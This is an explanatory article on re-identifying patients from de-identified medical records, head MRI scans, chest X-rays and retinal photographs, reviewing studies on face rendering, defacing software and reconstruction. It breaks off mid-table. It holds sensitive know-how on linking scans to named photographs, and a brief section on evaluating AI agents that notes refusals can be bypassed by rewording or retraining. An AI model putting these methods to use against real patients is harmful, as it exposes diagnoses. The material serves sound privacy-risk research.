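# AI re-identification of people from medical and biometric data, and how to evaluate it

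## What re-identification is and how it is measured

Re-identification means linking a record stripped of its identifiers back to the person it describes. Hospitals and universities share medical records and scans on a large scale because research depends on them, and they remove the names first. Suppose a university publishes a collection of head MRI scans without names, each with the patient's age, sex and diagnosis. Someone who has a photograph of a colleague downloads the collection. A head MRI captures the skin as well as the brain, so software can draw a face from it. If the scan is detailed enough, the drawing looks close to a photograph, as Clunie, Taylor and colleagues (2024) explain in *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop on Medical Image De-identification*. If one of the drawn faces matches the colleague, the person who downloaded the scans learns the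 colleague's diagnosis.

### De-identification and linkage

De-identification means removing or altering identifiers so that a record no longer readily points to a person. Direct identifiers, such as a name, telephone number or medical record number, each pick out one person. Quasi-identifiers, such as age, sex or district, are harder to handle because none of them identifies anyone alone, but a combination may fit only one person. Auxiliary data is the outside information an intruder matches a record against, here the named photograph.

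The best-known demonstration of re-identification dates from 1997 and involved no images. A Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees had released records on about 135,000 employees and family members, with nearly a hundred details for each medical encounter. The agency believed the data was anonymous because it contained no names, but it still included ZIP code, birth date and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science at MIT, paid twenty dollars for the Cambridge voter list, which had the same three details next to each voter's name and address. The state's governor, William Weld, lived in Cambridge. According to *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002), six people on the list shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three who lived in his ZIP code.

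Sweeney estimated from 1990 census figures that ZIP code, sex and date of birth were probably enough to single out 87% of the US population. Philippe Golle later estimated 63%. To reduce this risk, Sweeney proposed k-anonymity, which means removing details or making them less precise until each record in a release has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. Any match on those quasi-identifiers then points to at least k records.

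It is debatable how much the Weld case proves. In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, Barth-Jones (2012) found from population figures that the voter list covered only about 55% of Cambridge. The list therefore could not rule out that the patient was an unregistered man with the same birth date and ZIP code. Using the 2000 census count of 174 men aged fifty in that ZIP code, Barth-Jones estimates a 62% chance that Weld was the only one with his birthday. This looks a bit low because it counts all 174 men, including the registered ones whom the voter list had already ruled out. If 35% of the 174 were unregistered, the share that Barth-Jones gives for the city's adults, the same calculation gives about 85%.

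The voter list alone could not confirm that the insurance record was Weld's, but press coverage did. He had collapsed at a graduation ceremony, and newspapers had reported the hospital, tests and diagnosis, which an intruder could check against the record. Few patients get that much publicity. Sweeney showed that three ordinary details can narrow a city down to a handful of people, but Barth-Jones showed that identifying one of them takes more information.

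The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives three conditions for linkage in its guidance on de-identification. The record must stand out from others, a data source with names must exist, and the intruder must have some way to relate the two. A pattern of blood pressure readings may be unique to one patient and still not identify them, since hardly anyone holds a list of names with blood pressure readings.

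US and EU law set different tests for when data no longer counts as identifiable. Under the Privacy Rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy statute, a hospital can de-identify data in two ways. Under Safe Harbor, it removes a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier, including names, dates more exact than a year, most places smaller than a state, fingerprints, voice prints and "full-face photographs and any comparable images". It also must not actually know that the remaining data could identify someone. Under expert determination, a qualified person analyses the data and documents that the risk of identification by an anticipated recipient is "very small". The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets no number for that level and accepts that some risk remains with either method. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no checklist. Under it, data is anonymous only if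 nobody could identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used", considering cost, time, technology and any additional information within reach. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation from the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, interprets this to mean that the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in practice but need not be zero. On this interpretation, the same dataset can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. Lawyers still disagree about both the US and EU standards, including whether a head scan is a "comparable image" under Safe Harbor.

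### Three matching tasks

An intruder might attempt any of three things. Verification compares one sample with one other, for example to check whether a scan shows a particular colleague. Identification compares one sample with many, in either direction. In a search for a known person, the intruder starts from a named photograph and looks through the published scans for the one that matches. In a search of the population, the intruder starts from a nameless scan and looks for its owner among everybody who might have been in the scanner. The collection being searched, called the gallery, holds perhaps a hundred scans when the target is a known colleague and may cover a whole city or country when the target is unknown.

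Clunie and colleagues call searching a dataset for a known person a "population-to-sample" attack, and searching the population for the person behind a scan a "sample-to-population" attack, which they describe as notably harder. One reason is that each person added to the gallery is another chance of a lookalike. The search also needs named photographs of the whole population, and Barth-Jones calls the idea that such complete records exist "the myth of the perfect population register". If the scanned person is missing from the gallery, the best match is someone else, and the score may still be high enough to look plausible. According to a reply at the workshop that Clunie and colleagues summarise, a realistic estimate of this risk for faces would be hard to get because it would require a new dataset and special consent to upload people's images to commercial face recognition services. Photograph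 collections are also scarce, especially for the elderly.

A known person, such as the colleague, may never have taken part in the study being searched. Experiments usually assume that the target is in the data. They measure closed-set identification, which *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) defines as a test that takes each person in the gallery in turn and checks whether the method finds the right record. A real intruder has to know or guess that the target is in the data, which in Weld's case was known from newspapers.

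*SoK*, Powar and Beresford's 2023 review of 94 attacks on the privacy of datasets, separates targeted attacks, which look for a particular person, from opportunistic ones, which look for anyone who can be identified. An opportunistic intruder can search a register for the most unusual entries and try only those, so a patient with a rare combination of details can be at high risk even when the average success rate is low.

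Rocher and colleagues give the average success rate an exact form. Take a table of n records and put together all the records that share the same quasi-identifiers. Someone in a group of four has one chance in four of being correctly picked out. The average over everyone, which they call correctness, is

κ = (1/n) × Σ 1/|S(x)|

where |S(x)| is the size of the group that contains record x. Each group contributes exactly 1 to the sum (four records at a quarter each, say), so κ is simply the number of groups divided by the number of records. In a growing gallery most newcomers land in a group that already exists. The records then increase faster than the groups, and κ falls.

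A method's success rate can fall abruptly as the gallery grows, so a rate quoted without a gallery size is not very informative. In one worked example from Rocher and colleagues, a method that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% of the time among 1,000 should be right only about 21% of the time among 10,000. Other methods decline far less. In their data, face recognition and the attribution of texts by writing style perform about equally well among 100 people. Beyond 100 to 1,000 people, attribution by writing style gets worse quickly, whereas they forecast that a single photograph of a face would still pick out the right person 62% of the time among all 7.53 billion people on Earth. That forecast calls for some caution because it extrapolates from a curve fitted to a million faces, and for machine learning methods the model was typically off by about 10 percentage points even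 when the gallery grew only tenfold. It also concerns matching photographs to photographs, which is easier than matching a photograph to a face rendered from a scan.

### Counting right and wrong names

Two measures describe how well an intruder does overall. Recall is the share of targets the intruder correctly identifies, and precision is the share of the intruder's identifications that are correct. An intruder who targets 100 patients, names ten and gets nine right has a recall of 9% and a precision of 90%. That is a poor result if the aim was to identify everyone in the dataset, but it still exposes nine patients.

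Face-matching software gives each pair of images a similarity score and accepts the pair as a match if the score is above a threshold. The true match rate is the share of same-person pairs it accepts, and the false match rate is the share of different-person pairs it accepts. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

Suppose that face recognition software has a false match rate of 0.1% and a true match rate of 90%, and that it returns everyone who scores above the threshold. In a gallery of 84 people, the size of an early experiment with head scans, each search returns an average of about 0.08 false matches (84 × 0.001). Over many searches for people who are in the gallery, about 92% of the names returned would be correct. In a gallery of one million, the software is just as accurate at comparing two faces, but each search returns about 1,000 false matches. The right person is still among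 the results nine times out of ten, but precision drops below 0.1%.

If the target were not in the gallery of 84, the software would still return a false match about 8% of the time.

Real systems are more accurate than the invented one. The US standards institute NIST runs a one-to-one face recognition test with a default false match rate of one in a million, according to the trade news site Biometric Update. At that setting, a mid-ranking algorithm from the company Iris ID missed about 1% of same-person pairs in one category of photographs. At that rate, a search would produce roughly one false match in a gallery of a million people and roughly 8,000 in a gallery of everyone alive. For one-to-many searches, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) treats the error rate as a function of the number of people enrolled and the threshold, rather than as a fixed property of the algorithm.

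Quasi-identifiers shrink the gallery before any face matching begins. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack, 2024) uses the example of a study that recruited adults aged 20 to 49 around Pittsburgh, a description that fits about 865,000 people. If the shared data show that the participant is a woman, the pool falls to about 423,000. Knowing that she is 25 to 29 reduces it to 70,000, and knowing that she is Black reduces it to about 6,500. With the invented rates above, the number of false matches falls from 865 to between six and seven, and precision rises from about 0.1% to 12%. That precision is too low to identify her, but the list of matches is short enough to check by hand.

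### Ability, willingness and safeguards

So far the intruder has been a person with some software. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as web search, might take over part of the work by collecting auxiliary data, comparing candidates and discarding those that do not fit. Evaluating such an agent involves three questions that are easily confused: what it can do, what it will do when asked, and what its safeguards prevent.

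If a tester gives a model a de-identified record and asks whose it is, and the model declines, the refusal is evidence about the model's willingness to identify people but not about its ability. The same model might give the right name if the request were worded differently, or if someone retrained it to stop declining. Another model might answer every time and always name the wrong person. Safeguards are a further layer that the developer builds around the model, such as a filter that blocks certain requests before an answer goes out, or monitoring that leads to a closed account. Either the safeguards or the model's own refusals can fail while the other holds.

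A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, regardless of what it does by default. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this as a question of what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish, separate from whether the model behaves as its developers intended. The model's uplift is how much more the actor can accomplish with it than with the tools they already have. For example, someone with a face recognition service and a folder of named photographs gains little from a model that can also compare faces.

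AI may make re-identification easier by reducing the human labour required. Barth-Jones argued that an intruder without inside knowledge of Weld's hospital stay would have had to find every man of about fifty among the 35,000 residents of one ZIP code and check his birth date, which was too much work for one person. That argument was fair in 2012, and it depended on how much work a person would have to do. An evaluation of an AI agent would have to state the gallery size and measure how much of that work the agent removes and how many of the names it returns are correct.

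## Matching head MRI scans to photographs

A head MRI scan is a three-dimensional grid of small boxes called voxels, often about a millimetre across. The brightness of each voxel depends on the tissue inside it. Air looks darker than skin, so software can trace the boundary between them and build a surface in the shape of the person's face. The software then adds simulated lighting and a viewpoint to produce a flat picture of the head. Radiologists use the same kind of rendering to look at anatomy.

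Face recognition software can treat a face rendered from a head MRI scan like any photograph. It checks whether the picture contains a face, measures the features and compares the measurements with those from other pictures. It depends on the shapes and relative sizes of the features, which mostly survive in the rendering. The face still looks odd because it has no hair or skin colour, the eyes are closed, the cheeks have sunk back because the person was lying down, and ear protection has often left dents in the sides of the head.

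Some scans do not give a usable face. Theyers, Zamyadi and colleagues (2021), in *Multisite Comparison of MRI Defacing Software Across Multiple Cohorts*, rendered scans of six volunteers from 12 scanners and submitted them to Microsoft's face recognition service, which could not find the faces. The researchers suspected that the cause was scan quality or distortion of the head inside the scanner. *A face-off of MRI research sequences by their need for de-facing* reports minimal match rates for diffusion, functional and ASL scans, which researchers use to study nerve fibres, brain activity and blood flow respectively. These scans tend to be distorted around the face. The risk comes mainly from detailed structural scans of the whole head, which are also among the scans that researchers share most.

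### The Mayo Clinic experiment

*Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software* (Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known test, from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. The researchers recruited 84 volunteers aged 34 to 89, spread across both sexes and every decade of age. Each had had a detailed head scan within the previous three months as a participant in studies of ageing and Alzheimer's disease. The researchers photographed each volunteer's face from five slightly different angles. They then built a model of the face from each scan and made ten pictures of each model with random lighting and viewpoints.

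The researchers loaded the pictures rendered from the 84 volunteers' scans into Microsoft's service as the gallery of possible matches, then submitted the volunteers' photographs. For each photograph, the service returned the 50 closest scans with confidence scores. The researchers added up these scores across each volunteer's five photographs to rank the scans. The right scan came first for 70 of the 84 volunteers (83%) and was in the top five for 80 (95%). Guessing would have put the right scan first about 1% of the time.

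Earlier attempts were much less successful. In one, 40% of human raters did better than chance at matching rendered MRI faces to photographs. In another, face recognition software from 2008 matched 27.5% of faces rendered from CT scans to photographs in a pool of only 29.

In the Mayo experiment, the software searched a small collection of scans for a known person, which is the easier direction of search. Other conditions were favourable too. Every volunteer's scan was in the collection, and the researchers took the photographs themselves, five per person, in a consistent way. The photographs were also recent. *Development of a defacing algorithm*, which covers CT scans of cancer patients, warns that two images taken close together in time can give misleadingly good matches. Three months is a short gap compared with the age of many photographs on social media.

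The software has improved since 2019. In *Comparing de-facing software MiDeFace and mri_reface according to privacy protection*, Schwarz, Prakaashana and colleagues (2025) report a later Mayo test in which the Microsoft service matched 203 of 207 people (98.1%) to the right scan. Microsoft has meanwhile begun to restrict access to its face recognition services to prevent misuse, so the Mayo team checked what someone could do with free software alone. In *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants*, Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025) used photographs and scans of 182 people to test several open-source programs designed for ordinary photographs. The best of them picked the right scan 58–59% of the time. Restricting the commercial product therefore makes a real difference, but an intruder would still have a better than even chance of picking the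 right scan from a gallery of that size.

*An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) cautions against treating such figures as the probability of re-identification in realistic conditions, because every scan in the test had a matching photograph.

### A search of the open web

In the Mayo study, each volunteer only had to be distinguished from the other volunteers. Steeg, Bohrer and colleagues (2024), in *Re-identification of anonymised MRI head images with publicly available software*, tried the harder task of matching an unnamed scan to a named photograph on the internet. The team, based at the University Hospital in Giessen, Germany, used four of its own members as subjects, three men and one woman aged 35 to 55. All four used social media, and web searches for their names returned photographs of them.

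Each participant had a type of head scan common in routine care. Someone with a background in biomedical science, but no specialist training in radiology or image computing, used free software to render the faces. The same person then submitted the renderings to a free public face search service that holds more than 800 million images from the web. Rendering and searching for each face took at most ten minutes.

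The team counted a participant as identified if a correct photograph was among the first five results. As a check, they first submitted an ordinary photograph of each participant, and the service found all four people. When they submitted front-facing renderings, it found two. One of these participants had four photographs online, which came 1st, 3rd, 12th and 60th out of 74 results. The other had one photograph, which came 4th out of 71. The results for the remaining two participants included no photographs of them.

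The four searches returned 284 results, of which only five were correct. For each participant, the service also repeatedly suggested a celebrity, including Lady Gaga and Boris Becker. The team knew it had not scanned Boris Becker, but an intruder often couldn't discard a wrong result so easily. If the record includes the patient's age, sex and region, those details would rule out many of the wrong names. Without them, the intruder would have several dozen faces to choose from and a fair chance of picking the wrong person.

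When the team added each participant's real hairstyle to the rendering, the service found all four. Only someone who already knew the participant could have done this, and random hairstyles did not bring either of the two participants the service had missed into the top five.

The service found two of the four participants, which is enough to show that this kind of identification is possible. If it had been guessing among hundreds of millions of images, even one correct result near the top would have been extremely unlikely. But the sample is too small to show how often identification works, because two out of four is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to about 93%. All four participants were of European descent, and the team chose them because they had photographs online, so even a precise rate would apply only to people the service can already find.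 The service missed the only woman. The researchers mention that face recognition can be less accurate for women, but with one woman in the study, the miss could just as well be chance.

Steeg and colleagues describe their results as more qualitative than quantitative and call for larger studies. To comply with German and EU data protection rules, they enrolled only members who fully understood what they were agreeing to, and they expect the same rules to make further research difficult.

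### How match rates hold up in larger populations

Jwa and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how the Mayo match rates would change in a pool as large as the Pittsburgh population described earlier. They started from the match rates for defaced scans, not intact ones, because they wanted to know whether researchers can safely publish scans after defacing, which means removing, blurring or replacing the face.

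*Changing the face of neuroimaging research* (Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues, 2021) reports a follow-up study of 157 people. According to Jwa and colleagues, Microsoft's software matched 97% of the intact scans to photographs, and 10% after the researchers ran pydeface, a widely used program that deletes the face. To simulate a more skilled intruder, the researchers then filled the gap in each defaced scan with an average face, and the match rate rose to 38%. The average face probably helps because recognition software needs something that looks like a whole face before it will compare anything, and the rest of the head still has the person's own shape.

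In the simulation, each person is a list of 1,000 random numbers that stand for facial features. The researchers added random noise to the list to imitate a second image of the same person. A simple program then looked for the closest match in the whole population. The researchers adjusted the noise until the program was right about 10% of the time among 157 people, or 38% of the time to represent the skilled intruder. They then kept the noise fixed and enlarged the population.

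| Pool of candidates | Defaced scans | Defaced scans filled in with an average face |
|---|---|---|
| 157 (the Mayo sample) | 9.6% | 37.6% |
| 6,500 (Black women aged 25 to 29) | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| 70,000 (women aged 25 to 29) | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 423,000 (women aged 20 to 49) | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| 865,000 (adults aged 20 to 49) | 0.03% | 0.6% |

In the largest pool, a search with an ordinary defaced scan would succeed about once in 3,300 attempts. Jwa and colleagues conclude that defacing works well enough to be best practice for openly shared data, but they describe the skilled intruder's 8.6% success rate as concerning.

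The simulation may overstate how well defacing protects people. It adds the same amount of noise to every scan, which leaves each one slightly recognisable, whereas in the Mayo data the defacing failures were concentrated in a few people. Pydeface left part of the face in 13% of the scans, and the software was highly accurate at matching these partial faces to photographs. If nearly all the matches came from that 13%, the match rate in a large population depends on how distinctive a partial face is. If the software could still recognise one in ten of these people among 865,000, the overall match rate would be 1.3%, about forty times the simulated figure. Jwa and colleagues used a simulation because nobody has a dataset of photographs and scans large enough to settle this.

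Steeg and colleagues compare their 50% success rate with the simulated 0.6% and infer that the real risk is higher than researchers had assumed. The comparison is unfair because the 50% is for intact scans and the 0.6% is for defaced ones. When the Giessen team defaced the scans of the two participants it had identified, the service no longer found either. That result fits the simulation, though two people is again a very small sample.

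Jwa and colleagues also acknowledge that an intruder who knows the target took part in a study has to search only that study. Their example is the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), which shares its scans with other researchers. It has about 5,000 participants at roughly 50 centres, so an intruder who knows where the target lives may need to consider only about 100 people. The Mayo match rates then apply with little adjustment.

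As of 2024, Jwa and colleagues knew of no successful attack on brain imaging data outside academic demonstrations. They suggest that intruders have little incentive, because much of what a typical psychology study records about a participant is easier to learn from search histories or social media. They accept that this argument is weaker for clinical data. In an Alzheimer's study, a participant's scan may be linked to a diagnosis, genetic results and memory test scores, which are unlikely to be on social media.

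### Removing or replacing the face

Defacing programs differ in how much of the scan they remove and what they replace it with. Skull-stripping, the most thorough option, deletes everything except the brain. Blurring the face keeps the most information, but Theyers and colleagues left blurring programs out of their comparison because a suitable model can undo the blur.

Most of the common programs delete the face and keep the rest of the head. Pydeface lines up a ready-made mask with the scan and deletes whatever the mask covers. Mri_deface estimates how likely each voxel is to be face or brain, and deletes the voxels that might be face and cannot be brain. Quickshear draws a plane between the face and the brain and deletes everything on the face side.

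The Mayo Clinic's program, mri_reface, replaces the face instead, so the output still looks like a complete head. *Balancing privacy and performance*, a study of how defacing affects automated brain measurement, explains that the program fits an average face to the patient's head, replaces the real face with it and adjusts the brightness so that the new face blends with the rest of the head.

Defacing programs often fail. Theyers and colleagues ran six of them on 300 scans of people aged 3 to 85. Three raters passed a result if it showed no more than one partial facial feature and had lost no brain tissue. The two best programs, afni_refacer and pydeface, passed on 89% and 83% of scans. Most of afni_refacer's failures were in the youngest group, aged 3 to 20, and most of pydeface's were in the oldest, aged 44 to 85. A program tested only on students could therefore fail more often in a dementia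 study.

The Mayo match rates are more useful than a visual check, which does not show whether software can still recognise the person. In the test with 207 people, mri_reface reduced matches from 98.1% to 8.2% (17 people), and MiDeFace, a newer program, reduced them to 11.6% (24 people). Guessing would give about 0.5%, so both programs leave some identifying information in the scans. Pydeface had a similar rate of 10% in the smaller 2021 test, but this rose to 38% when the intruder filled the gap with an average face, which isn't possible with mri_reface because it leaves no gap.

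ADNI chose mri_reface for its current phase, ADNI-4, mainly because it was the only program of the four tested that never altered the brain in the image. *Implementation and Validation of Face De-Identification (de-facing) in ADNI-4* (Schwarz, Tosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the selection. A committee of imaging experts considered 11 published techniques and tested four on 183 scans of 61 racially and ethnically diverse participants. All four had similarly small effects on brain measurements. The committee judged privacy by inspecting rendered heads and did not report a match rate. The centres now send their scans to a central archive, the Mayo Clinic defaces them, and trained analysts inspect each scan before release and correct any failures by hand. This inspection probably matters as much as the choice of program, since a match rate of 8% for automatic defacing partly reflects failures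 that a person could notice.

Much of the evidence for mri_reface comes from the team that developed it. The ADNI committee drew on several other institutions, which partly offsets this, but an independent measurement of match rates would be useful.

CT and PET scans raise the same problem to a lesser degree. At the 2023 workshop that Clunie and colleagues summarise, the Mayo team reported that the Microsoft service matched 78% of intact CT scans and 5% of those processed with mri_reface. For PET scans, which show where a radioactive tracer collects in the body, the rates were 32–41% before processing and at most 3.5% after. How much of a face appears in a PET scan depends on the tracer, the dose and the scanner. Because of this variation, the experts in Pernet and colleagues' paper raised their risk rating for unprocessed PET during their discussions, and they recommend removing the face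 when in doubt.

### Rebuilding a deleted face

Theyers and colleagues wrote in 2021 that deleting facial voxels, unlike blurring them, rules out any reversal. This is still true in the sense that no program can recover the deleted data, but a model trained on many complete heads can estimate the missing face. It generates a face that fits the remaining forehead, ears, jaw and tissue around the skull, whose shape and thickness are related to the shape of the face.

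In *Pitfalls of defacing whole-head MRI*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), at Vanderbilt University and elsewhere, tested how good such guesses are. They used diffusion models, which many AI image generators use to turn random noise into an image step by step. They trained the models on scans of 180 people and tested them on 484 others, 469 of whom came from a different dataset. One model generated a coarse version of the missing face, and another added the detail.

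The researchers measured the average distance between the surface of the rebuilt face and the surface of the real one, and compared it with the distance between an average face and the real one. In the external group of 469, the rebuilt faces were significantly closer to the real ones than the average face was for all four face-deleting programs tested, including pydeface and mri_deface. The models failed on skull-stripped scans, where the rebuilt faces were further from the real ones than the average face was. These scans show only the brain, which gave the models too little information about the shape of the face.

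These distances don't measure match rates, because a rebuilt face can be closer to the right person than the average face is and still be too far away for recognition software to identify that person. The Mayo result gives some reason for concern, since even an average face raised the match rate for pydeface from 10% to 38%, and a better guess might raise it further. Estimating the increase would require running the rebuilt faces against photographs of the same people.

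Members of the same group, this time with Schwarz as a co-author, then attacked mri_reface in a conference poster, *Red Teaming mri_reface* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They trained and checked a model on 200 scans and tried three increasingly sophisticated ways of recovering the original faces from 469 other scans. The simplest gave realistic faces that did not resemble the participants. The most sophisticated gave the best-looking faces, but these were no closer to the real ones than an average face was. An attacker has difficulty telling which parts of the head are false, because mri_reface blends its substitute into the rest of the head, whereas a deleted face leaves an obvious hole. mri_reface also replaces a larger area.

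This is good evidence that replacing a face resists reconstruction better than deleting it, at least with current models. But some scans can still be recognised after mri_reface, since the Mayo team matched 8.2% of such scans to photographs without any reconstruction.

### What defacing costs

In 2019, Schwarz and colleagues noted that researchers rarely used defacing software because it could make measurements of brain volume and the thickness of the cortex less accurate. More recent tests suggest that the loss of accuracy is small for ordinary brain research. The Mayo comparison of mri_reface and MiDeFace found small effects with both programs in 300 ADNI participants, half of whom had Alzheimer's disease. In the ADNI-4 validation, defacing changed one standard measure of brain shrinkage by less than 0.05% on average. Theyers and colleagues found no significant differences, and the slight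 ones they saw were no larger than those caused by using different file-conversion software.

Programs designed around typical heads could do worse on unusual ones. *Facial feature removal in magnetic resonance imaging scans* tested mri_reface on adults with Down syndrome. The program failed on 2 of these 39 adults and on none of the 78 people in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. Its effect on measurements of the cortex differed between the groups by less than 0.01 mm.

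Defacing interferes more with research when the face is near what researchers want to study. Radiotherapy researchers share scans together with the planned radiation dose, and for head and neck cancer the dose passes through the tissue that a defacing program alters. In *Assessment of Defacing Techniques on Medical Images for Radiation Therapy*, mri_reface did well on the dose comparison for brain patients but much worse for head and neck patients, probably because its average face, made for brain imaging, fitted them badly.

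Defacing also destroys information that researchers may later find a use for. For example, Gao and colleagues tried to predict the density of muscles in the abdomen, thigh and shin from the facial part of a head MRI, and checked the predictions against CT scans of the same people. Muscle density is related to general health, but a head scan is not an obvious place to look for it. Predictions from intact scans correlated significantly better with the real values than predictions from defaced scans. For the shin, the correlation was statistically significant with intact scans but not after defacing with any of the methods.

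Based on both experiments, Gao and colleagues argue that deleting the face is a poor compromise because it discards useful data without reliably protecting anyone. They suggest that researchers could instead publish skull-stripped scans with face and skull measurements taken beforehand, or share intact scans under rules that restrict access and use. Their argument is strongest against programs that delete the face. It predates the 2026 test of mri_reface, which suggests that replacing the face protects participants better, though it loses the same facial data.

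### What remains without a face

Skull-stripping prevents face recognition, but the brain itself is also distinctive. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) cites a test of four defacing methods in which software could still re-identify 66–73% of the subjects by comparing features of their brains. Defacing doesn't prevent this because it is designed to leave the brain unchanged.

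A match like this reveals a name only if the intruder has another brain scan with the name attached, and such scans are much harder to get than photographs. Pernet and colleagues give this difference a lot of weight. Their panel of researchers rated 34 types of brain imaging data from one to five on how likely each was to lead to a named person, and separately on how well it distinguished one individual from another. Only one type, unprocessed structural MRI and CT scans, was classed as "identifiable", with a four for re-identification. Scans without a face and scans without a skull each got a two for re-identification and a four for distinctiveness.

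These ratings are expert opinions, and seven people settled the ones for structural scans. The panel is mostly researchers who work with brain images and includes Jwa, so its agreement with the simulation is not entirely independent. The ratings also apply only to people without visible abnormalities of the skull or brain, and they leave out the age, sex and diagnosis that usually accompany a scan. Still, they are low mainly for a reason that is easy to check, which is that anyone can find named photographs on the internet but there is no comparable public collection of named brain scans. Hospitals do hold named scans, sometimes of the same people who volunteer for research, and Pernet and colleagues accept that matching against hospital records can work. They answer that hospitals control and monitor access to those records, so the protection depends on keeping intruders out.

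## Matching X-rays, retinal images and genomes to people

Chest X-rays and photographs of the back of the eye show anatomy that differs from person to person and changes slowly, so software can often tell that two images come from the same patient, even though the images don't show a face. As with brain scans, the match reveals the patient's name only if one of the images already has a name attached.

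### Metric learning

Attempts to match medical images to people predate modern AI. *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues, 2026) cites work from as early as 2001 that tried to recognise patients by measuring how closely a chest X-ray matched an earlier one. Those methods used hand-written rules. Newer systems mostly use metric learning, in which a neural network learns from examples which features to compare.

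The network turns each image into a list of numbers, which act as the coordinates of a point. In training it receives many images labelled by patient, and the training process adjusts it until images of one patient land close together and images of different patients land far apart. A common training rule takes three images at a time: a starting image a, another image p of the same patient, and an image n of somebody else. The penalty for getting the distances wrong is

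max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

where d is the distance between two points and m is a fixed margin. If the same patient's images are 0.5 apart, the other person's image is 0.6 away and the margin is 0.3, the penalty is 0.2. Training moves the points until the gap is at least 0.3 and the penalty falls to zero. Most triplets are easy and teach the network little, so Vargas Quiros and colleagues concentrated on the hard ones, where two photographs of one eye look different or photographs of two people look alike.

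A trained network can also map images of patients who were not in its training data to points. For verification, the software checks whether two points are closer than a threshold. For identification, it ranks everyone in the gallery by distance from the new image. Neither task requires retraining the network for a particular target. The training data doesn't need names, only labels that show which images come from the same patient. Public research collections usually have such labels because researchers need to follow patients over time.

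### Chest X-rays

In 2017 Google cancelled the release of 100,000 chest X-rays two days before publication, after the US National Institutes of Health warned that the images still contained personal information. De-identification is meant to remove such information. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021) recount the episode in *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature* and explain that de-identification does not address identification from the patient's anatomy. To their knowledge, they were the first to show that deep learning can recover a patient's identity from chest X-rays.

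They used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Their network has two identical branches, one for each image, and combines their outputs into a score for how likely the two images are to show the same patient. They tested it on 100,000 pairs of images from patients who were not in the training data. In half the pairs, both images showed the same patient.

The network reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.9940 and an accuracy of 95.55%. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that the network scores a random same-patient pair higher than a random different-patient pair. Random guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy is the share of all pairs that the network classifies correctly at one particular threshold. Here it accepted 46,434 of the 50,000 same-patient pairs and wrongly accepted 889 of the 50,000 different-patient pairs.

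The 95.55% accuracy comes from a test in which half the pairs were genuine matches, so it does not show that the network could reliably identify someone in a search, where almost no pairs match. The network's false match rate was about 1.8%, so comparing one X-ray with a single image from each of 30,805 patients at the same threshold would produce roughly 550 false matches and at most one correct match.

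Ranking the candidates works much better than accepting everyone above a threshold. When Packhäuser and colleagues used the system to find the most similar images, the top result came from the right patient 99.6% of the time. This was closed-set identification, since the test can include only patients with at least one other image in the collection.

The network can often match a patient's X-rays even after the patient has changed considerably. A version with slightly higher recall recognised 97% of same-patient pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of pairs taken twelve years apart. New diseases made almost no difference, even when they visibly changed the lungs. To check whether the network was relying on surgical clips and other foreign objects, the researchers tested it on a small set of images without any, and it did equally well. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the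 score mainly highlighted the shape of the lungs and ribs.

The researchers also tested the network on two other collections without retraining it, in case it had learned quirks of the place where its training images were made. Accuracy was 94.4% on CheXpert, another large public set, and 91.8% on a collection of COVID-19 images. Accuracy fell somewhat, but far too little for quirks of the first collection to explain the result. The amount of training data mattered more. The AUC rose from 0.861 with 100,000 training pairs to 0.990 with 800,000, and a further change in training raised it to 0.994.

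*Graph-of-Differences* (2026) cites similar findings for CT scans and microscope images of tissue. It also notes that accuracy does not show which structures a model is comparing, and proposes a method that compares matching parts of the anatomy so that a clinician can check the decision. Such checks matter because re-identification has ordinary uses in hospitals and research, such as linking a patient's scans over time or removing duplicates from a dataset. In *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images*, for example, the software compares the preliminary image from a new CT scan with stored ones, then labels the whole scan with the patient details from the closest match.

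### Retinal photographs

The blood vessels at the back of the eye form a pattern that differs even between identical twins. Vargas Quiros and colleagues trained a metric-learning system on photographs of this pattern to catch patient mix-ups. In many clinics, staff type in the patient's identifier before taking the photograph, and a mistake can put the photograph in another patient's record. A doctor might then think a disease has appeared or vanished between visits when the photographs show different people.

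The training images came from the Rotterdam Study, which has followed residents of one district of the city since 1990. The study has 327,519 retinal photographs of 15,705 people, taken with several kinds of camera and in some cases more than 32 years apart. The researchers treated each eye as a separate identity, since the left and right eyes differ and staff sometimes confuse them. They trained the system on 21,851 eyes and set aside 6,243 others for testing. They then tested it, without retraining, on photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and from the Age-Related Eye Disease Study (AREDS), which recruited older Americans in the 1990s.

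For each test photograph, the system searched only photographs from earlier dates, as it would have to in a clinic.

| Collection | Average number of eyes searched | Earlier photographs per eye | Right eye ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam Study | 4,436 | 3.3 | 99.7% |
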